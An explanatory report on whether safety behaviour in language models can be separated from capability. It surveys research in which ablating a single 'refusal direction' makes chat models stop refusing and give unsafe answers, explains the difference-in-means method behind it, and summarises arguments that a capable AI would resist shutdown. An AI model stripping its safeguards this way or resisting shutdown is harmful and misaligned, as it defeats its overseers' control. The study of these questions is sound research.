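# Whether safety behavior can be separated from general capability inside neural networks

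## What it means for safety and capability to be separable

Companies train large language models, which are neural networks that produce text, to have both capability and safety behavior. Capability is what a model can do, including mathematics, coding, recall and reasoning. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Safety behavior is conduct that training instills to prevent harm. Researchers have mostly studied one kind, refusal, in which a model declines a request, mostly because the request is harmful.

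Safety behavior is *separable* from capability if someone can remove or change it without a comparable loss of capability. It is *entangled* with capability if both depend on the same weights or internal representations, so that changing one changes the other. If safety behavior depends on a small, removable part of the model, anyone with a copy of the weights can remove that part and keep the model's capabilities. Separability also matters for the coupling claim, the idea that training values and competence together makes them stay together later.

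### Two rounds of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge amount of text. The result is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training methods, explains that a base model continues text rather than answering it. If someone types in a question, the model may well produce a list of further questions.

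Post-training turns that predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good responses. Preference tuning uses people's choices between pairs of the model's own answers. Developers may then add reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the outcome, such as math problems with known answers. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, gained language capabilities from pretraining on large, diverse datasets. "Substantial post-training" then aimed to make it an effective assistant with the values in Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how its models should act.

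Post-training is usually smaller than pretraining, sometimes by a lot. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), most of Trinity Large's computing time went to pretraining, which left room for only a light post-training phase. Fine-tuning also used smaller steps, with a learning rate that peaked at a tenth of the pretraining maximum.

The split between pretraining and post-training doesn't cleanly match the split between capability and safety. Some post-training, such as reinforcement learning on checkable problems, is meant to improve reasoning. Post-training also generally adjusts the weights that pretraining produced rather than adding a separate safety module. To find out whether safety and capability are separable, researchers have to look at what the network computes.

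### The residual stream and its directions

Today's language models are mostly transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector (a long list of numbers), called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out this view of transformers, in which the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the output of every layer so far.

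Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens, which is how a pronoun can get connected to a name three lines earlier. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time and applies a nonlinear transformation to its vector. Both add their results back into the stream:

after attention = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

after the MLP = after attention + MLP(after attention)

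Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes an input. They change with each input, whereas the weights are learned in training and stay fixed while the model runs. The scheme above omits some steps, such as the rescaling of vectors between layers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, uses the simplified form because it makes clear that many components contribute to one shared stream.

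All of a model's layers share the residual stream's limited number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues put that number at hundreds in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Whatever one layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

A direction is a vector of length 1 in this space. Researchers treat a direction as representing one feature, such as a text's language or sentiment. The dot product r·x of a direction r and an activation vector x gives the amount of the feature in x. Several directions span a subspace. The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the subspace its outputs span, so a rank-one matrix can only output multiples of a single direction, and a rank-two matrix can only output combinations of two directions.

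Rank matters here because of the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training far fewer numbers than the model contains. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze each original weight matrix W₀ and trained only a small addition to it, BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model ran on W₀ + BA. In GPT-3, where the full rank was 12,288, an addition of rank one or two could be enough. A square matrix of that size holds about 151 million numbers, and a rank-one addition to it needs 24,576. Large changes in behavior can evidently come from changes to the weights that are very small in rank.

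### Removing one direction: a worked example

Directional ablation subtracts from an activation vector its component along one direction. With r of length 1, the formula is

x' = x − (r·x)r

Real models use thousands of dimensions, but three are enough to illustrate the calculation. If x = (5, 5, 2) and r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the component of x along r is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7r, which is (4.2, 5.6, 0), from x leaves x' = (0.8, −0.6, 2). The dot product of r and x' is zero, so the feature has been removed.

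Now suppose that later layers use the same vector for skills. One skill depends on the component along (0, 0, 1), which is 2 both before and after the ablation, so that skill is unaffected. Another depends on the component along (1, 0, 0), which drops from 5 to 0.8. This second skill has nothing to do with the behavior that r stands for, but the ablation changes its component because its direction isn't perpendicular to r (the cosine between them is 0.6).

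The general rule drops out of the formula. For a skill that reads along a unit direction u,

u·x' = u·x − (u·r)(r·x)

Since u and r both have length 1, u·r is the cosine of the angle between them. The skill's reading therefore falls by this cosine times r·x, which here is 0.6 × 7 = 4.2.

Either factor can make the fall small. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models with seven or eight billion parameters, typically have a cosine of around 1/64. With a cosine that small, the fall would be about 0.11 instead of 4.2. But features aren't random directions, and a network that represents more features than it has dimensions can't keep them all at right angles.

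The other factor, r·x, depends on the input. If x had been (4, −3, 2), then r·x would have been zero and ablation would have changed nothing, even for the skill with a cosine of 0.6. So scores on a benchmark of harmless questions, which may barely activate a refusal feature, can hardly change after ablation even when the skill and the feature overlap. Steering instead adds a fixed multiple of r to the activations, which shifts the reading along u by that multiple times the cosine on every input, whether or not the feature was present.

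All of this holds exactly for one linear reading at one point in the network, but only approximately once later, nonlinear layers are involved. Raj (2026), *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested how well these angles predict interference in practice, using four models and seven behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Raj steered along one behavior's direction, measured the effect on another behavior, and compared it with the cosine between the two directions. Across 1,176 such measurements, the rank correlation was 0.29, where 1 would mean that the cosine ordered the effects perfectly. For the size of the effect, ignoring its sign, the correlation was close to zero. A small angle between two directions is therefore a reason to suspect interference, but confirming it requires an intervention.

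### What counts as removed, and what counts as intact

A safety behavior S can be defined as separable from a capability C if some change to the weights or activations removes S and leaves C within a stated margin of its original level. Without the margin, the claim means very little, because almost any change to a network moves some score.

Raj's study shows how much turns on the choice. It allowed steering to cost at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three benchmarks, counting the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, and then rechecked the chosen settings on fresh questions. With the 1-point margin, only 9 of 24 settings kept both their effect on behavior and the required capability. With 3 points, 40 of 55 did. (Some failures at 1 point may be sampling noise, as Raj notes, since the confidence bounds are wide compared with so tight a limit.)

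The choice of tests matters as much as the margin. Raj also tried the 3-point settings on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that had not been used to choose them, and scores fell by about 10 points on average. That figure is imprecise, because the test had only 64 questions and only 14 of the 56 individual drops were statistically clear. Still, "capability intact" clearly meant intact on the benchmarks used to choose the settings.

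Three tests help in judging what an intervention has found:

- **Necessity:** removing the direction or component abolishes the behavior.
- **Sufficiency:** adding it produces the behavior where it would not otherwise occur.
- **Specificity:** nothing else changes.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, report that one direction passes the tests of necessity and sufficiency for refusal. These terms are weaker here than in logic, as *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) cautions about its own use of them. Removing a direction may eliminate a behavior on the tested prompts but not on others. And if adding a direction produces the behavior, another direction might do so equally well.

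Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. A successful intervention identifies what they call a control handle, something that changes the behavior under the tested conditions. It doesn't establish that the handle is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that it will work on new kinds of prompt. They also reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and judged that roughly half could be read as going beyond the evidence.

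Researchers use "specificity" in two senses. An intervention can be called specific because a matched random intervention fails to produce the same effect, or because it changes nothing other than the target behavior. Raj's steering was specific in the first sense. The learned directions shifted the target behavior by 0.124 on average (on a scale from 0 to 1), while random directions of the same size did almost nothing. But the same interventions also lowered the math scores. The random comparison shows that the effect comes from the particular direction, but it doesn't measure side effects. Because separability depends on side effects, this report uses "specificity" in the second sense from here on.

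### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists faced the same problem of inference long before language model researchers did. *Methods matter*, a primer on techniques for interfering with brain function, gives the standard definitions of dissociation and double dissociation. A dissociation occurs when damage to one brain area impairs function A but spares function B. In a double dissociation, damage to a different area also impairs B but spares A. The textbook example, which *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* also uses, is that damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

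The reverse case matters because a single dissociation can occur even when two abilities depend on the same process. Suppose that refusal needs the shared process at 90% of full strength, while arithmetic needs it at only 50%. Damage that reduces the process to 70% will abolish refusal and spare arithmetic. The two abilities will look separate, although refusal is only more fragile.

A double dissociation rules this out, as *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves. Suppose a single process drives both abilities, and strengthening it never makes either one worse. If arithmetic is better in the second damaged case than in the first, the process must be stronger in the second. But if refusal is worse there, the process must also be weaker. It can't be both, so no single process of this kind can drive both abilities.

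If a language model stops refusing harmful requests but can still do mathematics, that is a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require the reverse case, in which the model can no longer do mathematics but still refuses. Even then, the two results wouldn't prove that the model contains a refusal module and a mathematics module. *Systemic neuropsychology*, a 2026 paper on brain function, cites a substantial older literature that found double dissociations in distributed networks, including artificial ones, that have no separable modules in the strong sense.

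### Localized, low-dimensional, free to remove

Discussions of separability often conflate three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether safety behavior is localized, meaning that a small share of the network's components carries it out. The second is whether it is low-dimensional, meaning that one or a few directions are enough to control it. The third is whether it can be removed without reducing capability.

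A behavior can be localized and still be hard to remove without harming other behaviors. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines the circuits for six tasks in five models, where a circuit is the small set of components that matters most for a task. When the circuits were made up of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, knocking out a task's own circuit hurt that task only 0.7 percentage points more than knocking out another task's circuit did. With a second method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits were small but largely overlapped. In one model, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of those were MLP blocks, which seem to serve as general infrastructure.

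When Li and Subramani worked with individual neurons, the gap rose to between 27 and 29 points, so whether a behavior looks entangled depends partly on the size of the components being studied. They add that their findings apply less directly to interventions on directions, which leave the components in place.

Low-rank adapters are the opposite case. An adapter can make small changes in every layer, so its effect on the weights need not be localized. Yet Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting the adapter's update, BA, recovers the original weights, which restores everything the model could do before. Subtraction also removes everything the adapter taught, including useful skills. Undoing a whole round of post-training has the same drawback, because it restores the base model and removes the assistant's other learned behavior along with its refusals.

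We can infer even less from low dimension about where in the network the computation happens. To decline a harmful request, the network has to process the request, detect that it is harmful, pass that result on, and compose a refusal. A single direction can carry the result from one stage to the next, while the stages on either side involve components all over the network. *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers, found narrow channels of this kind, in which models write features into low-rank subspaces for later layers to read, and identified one in GPT-2 with only three dimensions.

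Refusal seems to work this way. In a small chat model, Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. Those heads normally draw on the part of the prompt that contains the harmful instruction. Ablating the direction discards what the heads write, but it doesn't change the heads themselves or the language processing that feeds them. This simple change suppresses refusal without showing whether the model's detection of harmful requests shares circuitry with its other capabilities.

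Joshi and colleagues caution that a concept may occupy a subspace of several dimensions rather than a single direction. Any one direction that researchers extract would then capture only part of the concept, and two teams with different data might find different directions for the same behavior.

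## Three views on whether values come apart from skills

Much of the debate about whether an AI's values can be separated from its skills took place before researchers had isolated a direction for refusal. The debate was about generalization, which is how well something learned in training carries over to situations unlike those in training. Participants asked whether alignment (an AI's pursuit of what people want from it) generalizes as far as capabilities do. For example, if developers train an AI to behave well and it later becomes far more capable, will it still behave well?

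Separability is a different matter, because it concerns what happens when someone deliberately alters a network's weights or activations. But each side of the debate had a view of how values relate to skills, and those views have implications for what researchers should find inside a network.

### Values as a detachable part

Nate Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Soares expects that some AI will eventually generalize well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. Soares also expects the AI's good behavior to prove shallow at the same moment, and calls this a "sharp left turn".

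The argument starts from what Soares calls an attractor well. Many kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because the same simple logic underlies them all, just as the same laws of arithmetic apply whatever is being counted. Systems that start out different therefore converge on the same abilities. But they can do so with almost any goal, and no comparable well pulls their goals toward what people want.

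Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, traced the difference to feedback, in a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the debate. When an AI has a false belief, reality "hits back". The AI makes wrong predictions, its training loss goes up, and gradient descent (which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss) corrects the fault. No such feedback corrects values that fit the training cases but go wrong on a wider range of cases.

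Two models could both decline every dangerous request in their training data, one based on how much harm an answer would do and the other based on alarming words. Both would have the same training loss, so the loss alone can't turn the word-matching model into the harm-sensitive one. Training also favors simple solutions, but *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that this mostly won't favor the harm-sensitive model. It says that the bias toward simplicity helps "acting smart" generalize more than it helps "acting aligned with human values", and that the main obstacle isn't the AI being confused about what its supervisors want.

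Soares's central analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who were good at passing on their genes, but it gave them hunger and a liking for sex, not a wish to spread genes. Even when humans could reason about genetic fitness, they didn't start to pursue it, and they invented condoms. Abilities that evolved in the ancestral environment later got humans to the Moon, but outside that environment, what humans wanted no longer matched what evolution had selected for.

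Soares also thinks that growing capability will break safety behavior, as well as outpace it. An AI with almost any goal will achieve more of it by staying switched on, so a trained habit of accepting shutdown conflicts with the rest of its planning. Soares imagines a lab that trains its AI to accept shutdown in video games and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. The good behavior lasts until the left turn, then breaks down. Soares therefore treats correct answers to moral questions as little evidence either way. In a 2023 exchange with Quintin Pope, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares wrote that an AI will obviously be able to figure out what humans want, and that the hard part is getting it to care.

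If all this is right, safety training adds patches to a system whose competence doesn't depend on them. Soares doesn't say where in a network the patches would sit, but one should expect them to form a thin, removable layer, since capabilities would develop in much the same way without them.

### Values and competence from one process

Pope, a machine learning researcher, thinks Soares has the comparison backwards. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope said that alignment generalizes much further than capabilities. People can judge outcomes that they are far from being able to bring about. Pope's example was molecular nanotechnology. Everyone knows that a nanofactory shouldn't take people apart, even though nobody knows the first 20 proteins in a sequence that would build one.

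Pope also rejects the analogy with evolution. *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) compares human and AI learning at three levels: the fixed instructions for learning (the genome or the training code), the store of what has been learned (the brain's connections or the network's weights), and the activations that apply what is stored to the situation at hand. Evolution acts on the genome, so it could influence human values only indirectly, by shaping the process that forms them. Pope likens this to trying to steer a plane to a particular airport when you can only choose the shape of its fuselage at takeoff. Gradient descent instead acts on the weights, which store both skills and values.

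Two further differences follow. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have selected for caring about it, whereas a language model will have a concept of human values while it is still in training. And a modern human isn't an ancestral human in a new environment. Each person learns afresh from different data, so the change in behavior between then and now doesn't show how one trained system generalizes. (Pope's explanation of why people like ice cream is that eating it activates their reward circuits. The lesson for developers is not to reward bad actions, which Pope admits isn't easy.)

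Pope's view of what values are bears most directly on a network's internals. Pope helped develop shard theory, which holds that values are many separate influences on decisions, each active only in certain contexts. For example, people sometimes hide Oreos from themselves. A person with one fixed trade-off between fitness and cookies would gain nothing by doing this, but it makes sense if one influence is active during planning and another takes over when an Oreo is in sight. Pope told AXRP that deep networks seem similarly "ensemble-y", with many partly independent pathways, and noted that swapping neighboring middle layers of a transformer usually does little damage.

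Nora Belrose and Pope develop the point in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They object to a picture, described by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which an AI has a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-achieving engine" that pursues whatever goal is in the slot. They point out that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained modules. They also quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who says that full separation would require a network to keep information its current goal doesn't need in case some other goal does. They think training produces a collection of context-dependent habits, and that people use the word "goal" to describe the resulting behavior.

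Millidge, in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), gives five reasons to think that values are the easy part:

- Reward models, which score an AI's outputs during training, are often just a small network or a single linear layer on top of the main model.
- An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can usually assume that it is bad. Acting well under uncertainty takes much more skill.
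- Judging is generally easier than producing, as checking a proof is easier than finding one.
- Most human problems come from not knowing what we want or not being able to get it. Few come from mistaking bad situations for good ones.
- Young children know what they want long before they are any good at getting it.

Millidge adds that human writing is full of discussion of values, so a model that learns to predict such text will pick up values with little extra effort, from the same data that it learns its skills from. Even so, Millidge lists several unsolved problems, including whose values to choose and how to instill them in an agent that acts largely on learned habit.

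Soares's distinction between knowing human values and caring about them is the obvious reply, and it has some force. But Pope answered that the argument was never just about knowledge. He argued that human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions, so an AI should be aligned before it is capable enough to destroy civilization. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) partly supports this, noting that pretraining on human text plausibly gives models human-like concepts such as helpfulness and harmlessness at a very early stage.

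Yet one of Pope's own examples shows how the connection can fail. Pretrained models often represent whether one sentence logically implies another. Pope told AXRP that when researchers fine-tune such a model to classify sentence pairs by implication, it sometimes relies instead on how many words the sentences share. Whether it uses implication or word overlap depends on the fine-tuning data.

Millidge's point about reward models also suggests that values can be easy to disconnect as well as easy to learn. If a single linear layer can turn a model's general knowledge into a judgment of good and bad, then the knowledge may be thoroughly entangled with capability while the part that uses it is small. Someone could remove that small part and leave the knowledge intact.

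The coupling claim, that values and competence trained together will stay together later, goes further than either Pope's or Millidge's argument. "Later" could mean during further learning, as the system becomes more capable, or when someone deliberately tries to remove the values. Pope and Millidge argue almost entirely about further learning, so showing that the values are easy to remove would not necessarily refute them.

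### Byrnes's attempt to judge

Byrnes thinks that both sides are right under different assumptions about how independently an AI works. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. Byrnes attributes this to a loop in which people generate ideas, select the ones that are coherent, and build on those. The loop works in any orderly universe, so capabilities carry over to new discoveries. But the loop also creates situations and options that nobody had in mind when training the system, and experiments can't show whether an outcome is good the way they can show whether an idea is true.

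Byrnes mostly agrees with Pope about the evolution analogy and replaces it with a story. A demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago, wanting them to be genetically fit. She gives them a learning algorithm and drives such as pain and a taste for sugar, checks that they behave well in Pleistocene Africa, and leaves. She returns today to find birth control, video games, and people taking Ozempic because they dislike the hunger drive she gave them. Ev designed the learning process and its rewards, much as AI developers do, so the objection that evolution is a different kind of process no longer applies. She got the right behavior in the test environment without making fitness an explicit goal, and that omission mattered more as humans gained the power to change their surroundings.

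Byrnes grants that preferences can reach well beyond abilities. Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, for instance, but is firmly against making one. An AI with a robust motivation to be helpful or obedient could likewise apply it to situations that no one foresaw. The disagreement is about whether the motivation would be robust. Byrnes considers three grounds for optimism:

- People could stay involved in every step. Byrnes accepts that this described how people used AI at the time, but doubts that it will last.
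- The AI's good motives could survive while it runs the loop alone. Byrnes finds this "neither fine-by-default nor doomed".
- Developers could do better than Ev, for example by examining the system's internals and engineering its motivation directly. Byrnes thinks this might work, but points out that there is no precedent for it.

Overall, Byrnes leans pessimistic. In 2025 Byrnes judged that no publicly available model ran the full loop to any significant degree, and concluded that observing those models couldn't settle the argument. This limits what experiments on refusal can contribute. They can test the accounts of a network's internal structure, but a model's current structure doesn't determine what its values would become after long independent learning.

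### Values trained early or late

Byrnes's answer depends on whether an AI's motivation is robust, and some researchers think that depends on when the motivation was trained. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) describes current practice as "putting lipstick on a pig", because developers build the skills first and add values afterward. On this view, it isn't surprising that people can get around those values. Unlike Soares's explanation, this one attributes weak safety behavior to the order of training, which developers could change.

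Aydin and colleagues propose including values in the training text from the first token onward. Developers would rewrite the text as the experience of a single narrator, so that *Moby Dick* would begin with a line such as "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*." Facts would come with a setting and a teacher. For example, a grandfather might explain forestry and talk about stewardship along the way. Simple ideas would come before hard dilemmas. Because the same "I" would narrate everything, it would link the model's knowledge, skills and values, which Aydin and colleagues expect to become "intrinsically much harder to separate". The model might then be less able to use its skills against its values. Existing models could do the rewriting, since their values hold up well enough when nobody is trying to subvert them.

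The paper offers no experiment to support this proposal and concedes that it might not solve alignment alone. The approach would also make models less adaptable, because developers would have to choose the values at the start and customers couldn't easily give the finished model a different role.

Other work offers some support for this view. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) questions the assumption that pretraining yields a neutral base and suggests that early tendencies may be hard to overwrite. However, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of alignment training between pretraining and post-training faded in situations far from the training data. Pope also welcomed work by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues that used human preferences throughout pretraining, because human reward circuits operate throughout life, including childhood.

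But a tendency that is hard to overwrite isn't necessarily entangled with capability. It could survive a great deal of further training and still depend on a single direction that someone with the weights could remove. And if early training makes good tendencies persist, it may make bad ones persist too.

### What each view predicts inside a network

Belrose and Pope come close to making a structural prediction when they reject the goal slot, and so do Aydin and colleagues when they expect values to become harder to separate. Most of the other predictions below are inferences from the arguments. The views differ on five points.

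| | Values are detachable | Values and competence are coupled | Timing decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Location of safety behavior** | A small addition to the network | Many context-dependent influences, in components that skills also use | Small after late training, widespread after early training |
| **Cost of removal** | Little loss of capability | A clear loss, especially on tasks that require judging what people want | Little loss after late training, a large one after early training |
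| **Broad values compared with refusal** | Both are removable | Refusal may be a narrow habit, but broad values such as honesty should be entangled | Depends on when the model learned each one |
| **Training method** | Early training alone won't bind values to skills | Affects which values the model learns, but any values should share its machinery | Determines whether values are separable |
| **Inference from removal to coupling** | Easy removal counts against coupling | Deliberate removal is weak evidence about further learning | Results from late-trained models may not apply to early-trained ones |

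Removing refusal from an ordinary chat model is a limited test of these views. If refusal can be removed with little loss of capability, that fits both the detachable view and the timing view, because developers usually train refusal late. Defenders of coupling can reply that refusal is only a small readout from a much larger body of knowledge about values. If removal greatly reduces capability, that is evidence against both the detachable view and the timing view's claim about late training. The views differ more sharply over broad values such as honesty, and over models whose developers put safety into pretraining.

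## Refusal as one direction in a model's activations

The strongest early evidence that safety behavior can be separated from general capability came from research on refusal. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues stopped 13 open chat models from refusing harmful requests by removing a single direction from their activations. Adding the same direction made the models refuse harmless requests. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Some had learned to refuse through preference tuning and others through supervised fine-tuning, so the result didn't depend on one company's training method.

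The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and much of the later work on refusal builds on it. The 13 models it studied are now several generations old, and refusal in some newer models doesn't fit a single direction as neatly.

### Finding the direction by subtraction

The method is called difference in means. The researchers gave a model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They recorded its residual stream near the end of each prompt, where the model is about to reply, and averaged the vectors in each set. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

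r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

Suppose the average activation is (5, 5, 2) on harmful prompts and (2, 1, 2) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is the one used in the worked example of ablation. The third component is zero because it is the same in both averages. In a real model, the subtraction cancels what the two sets of prompts have in common, such as being in English and asking for something, and leaves what differs between them on average.

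Each layer gives a different candidate direction, so the researchers tested the candidates on separate prompts and kept the one that worked best. They present the result as proof that such a direction exists, and don't claim to have found the best way to extract it.

The difference in means can't show what the direction represents, because the two sets of prompts differ both in whether the request is harmful and in whether the model is about to refuse. The direction might represent harm, danger, the decision to decline, or something without a convenient name. Arditi and colleagues call it the "refusal direction" but make no claim about what it represents.

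### Taking the direction out and putting it in

To test whether refusal depends on the direction, Arditi and colleagues ablated it at every layer of the network. They measured refusal by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" in the replies to 100 harmful requests. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies with such a phrase fell from 95% to 1%. A reply without these phrases can still be useless or harmless, so they also used a classifier to judge whether the content was unsafe. With the direction ablated, all 13 models largely stopped refusing and gave unsafe answers.

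The reverse test adds the difference vector to the activations while the model processes a harmless request. In the small example, adding (3, 4, 0) to the harmless average (2, 1, 2) gives the harmful average, (5, 5, 2). With the vector added, the models refused ordinary requests, and one declined to list three benefits of yoga.

Neither test would mean much if other changes of similar size had the same effect. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) checked this on OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Removing the refusal direction changed the model's decisions on 50 of 100 harmful requests, while removing any of five random directions in the same way changed none.

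However, the model answered a previously refused request in only 17 of those 50 cases. In the other 33, it refused a request it had previously answered. The intervention was much narrower than the one Arditi and colleagues used. When Reblitz-Richardson edited OLMo-3's weights so that they no longer added the direction to its activations, refusal fell to zero. Whether a direction counts as necessary for refusal can therefore depend on how the researcher removes it.

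### What happened to the models' other abilities

Ablation had little effect on how well models predicted ordinary text. Llama-3 8B's loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, rose from 2.348 to 2.362. The geometric mean of those probabilities therefore fell by about 1.4%.

Arditi and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks. Llama-3 70B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, fell from 79.9 to 79.8. Its score on GSM8K, a grade-school math test, fell from 91.2 to 90.8, or about five questions out of 1,319. Most of the other models showed similarly small changes on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

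The exception was TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. Scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each of the five families. If rises and falls were equally likely, all five would fall only about 3% of the time, so this is probably more than noise.

Arditi and colleagues think TruthfulQA scores drop because the benchmark includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. These are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss, so a model without its refusal direction would likely answer them differently. They also point out that earlier researchers saw a similar drop after removing safety behavior by fine-tuning.

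That is plausible, but it doesn't fully defend separability. Knowing that a conspiracy theory is false and saying so is a capability that people want from an assistant. If the refusal direction helps a model do this, it isn't used only for refusal. With a margin of one percentage point, refusal in Llama-3 70B is separable from performance on MMLU and GSM8K, but not clearly from performance on TruthfulQA, where the drops were between 1 and 3.5 percentage points.

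Good scores on the other benchmarks are weak evidence about abilities that involve thinking about harm, because most math and history questions probably activate the refusal direction very little. Later researchers have tested a wider range of skills and found less clear-cut results.

### One direction, within limits

The direction passes the tests of necessity and sufficiency for the 13 models and the prompts in the study. The evidence for specificity is good but incomplete, because of the TruthfulQA result and the choice of benchmarks. The study also shows only a single dissociation, because it did not test whether capability can be impaired without affecting refusal.

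A single direction can still carry the output of many components. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson traced which components write the refusal decision into the residual stream. The most important attention head accounted for only 11.7% of the heads' total contribution, and it took 67 heads to reach 80% of that total. MLPs supplied 38% of the combined contribution from all components.

The other main limitation noted in "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" is that it studied open models available in 2024, so the result might not carry over to proprietary, larger or later ones. Reblitz-Richardson tested four newer models. Removing one direction cut refusal from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1 8B.

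This method did not work on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. A direction taken from the end of the prompt reversed 4% of its refusals, and one from the end of its written reasoning reversed none. A third direction, averaged over the reasoning, stopped 88% of refusals, but only because the model began to produce incoherent text, so it clearly failed the specificity test.

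The Llama result calls for more caution because Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, removed a single direction from the same model and saw refusal fall from 98% to 1%. They used different prompts and, like Arditi and colleagues, ablated the direction throughout the network, while Reblitz-Richardson made a narrower edit. Llama-3.1's apparent resistance to the edit may therefore come more from the method than from the model. GPT-OSS is the better counterexample, although it is a single model.

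More than one direction may be able to control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes four directions, each of which produces a different style of refusal.

### Harm as a concept before safety training

Removing the direction shows that a chat model uses it, but doesn't show how the direction arose. Safety training might have created it from scratch, or the base model might already have represented harm, and safety training only had to connect that representation to refusal.

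Arditi and colleagues briefly examined whether refusal directions exist before safety training. They measured how strongly base models activated the directions found in the corresponding chat models. Harmful requests activated these directions more than harmless ones did, which suggests that safety training made use of a representation the base models already had.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They trained simple classifiers to tell malicious requests from normal ones using only a model's activations. The classifiers did no better than chance on the raw input vectors, but after the first few layers their accuracy passed 95%, in base models as well as chat models.

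Zhou and colleagues then translated the activations in the middle layers into the words they made most likely. In the chat version of Llama 2, malicious requests produced words with a negative tone, and normal requests produced positive ones. The base version showed no such pattern. In their account, pretraining teaches a model which requests are unethical, and safety training links that judgment to a negative reaction, which the last layers turn into the opening words of a refusal.

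The classifier result has two weaknesses. The malicious requests came from existing test sets, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so a classifier could have picked up differences in style as well as ethics. A classifier can also find information in a network that the network never uses.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports the broader point about pretraining. It examined seven model families and found that moral categories already had a recognizable geometry in the base models, and that post-training selectively altered this geometry.

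### Base models that already refuse

Representing harm is different from refusing to help with it. Base models do refuse some harmful requests, although most researchers had assumed they didn't. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) reports that three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, while the corresponding chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

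In two of the three models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding the chat version's refusal direction to the base version's activations raised refusals, and removing it nearly eliminated them. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training had strengthened a mechanism the base versions already had.

The two models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's refusals, which were common on the web by the time they were made. Both date from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, learned from older text. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and often amounted to saying that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Removing a single direction didn't stop them. In Vicuna, a chat model built from LLaMA 1, removing Vicuna's own direction stopped refusals, but removing LLaMA 1's direction did not.

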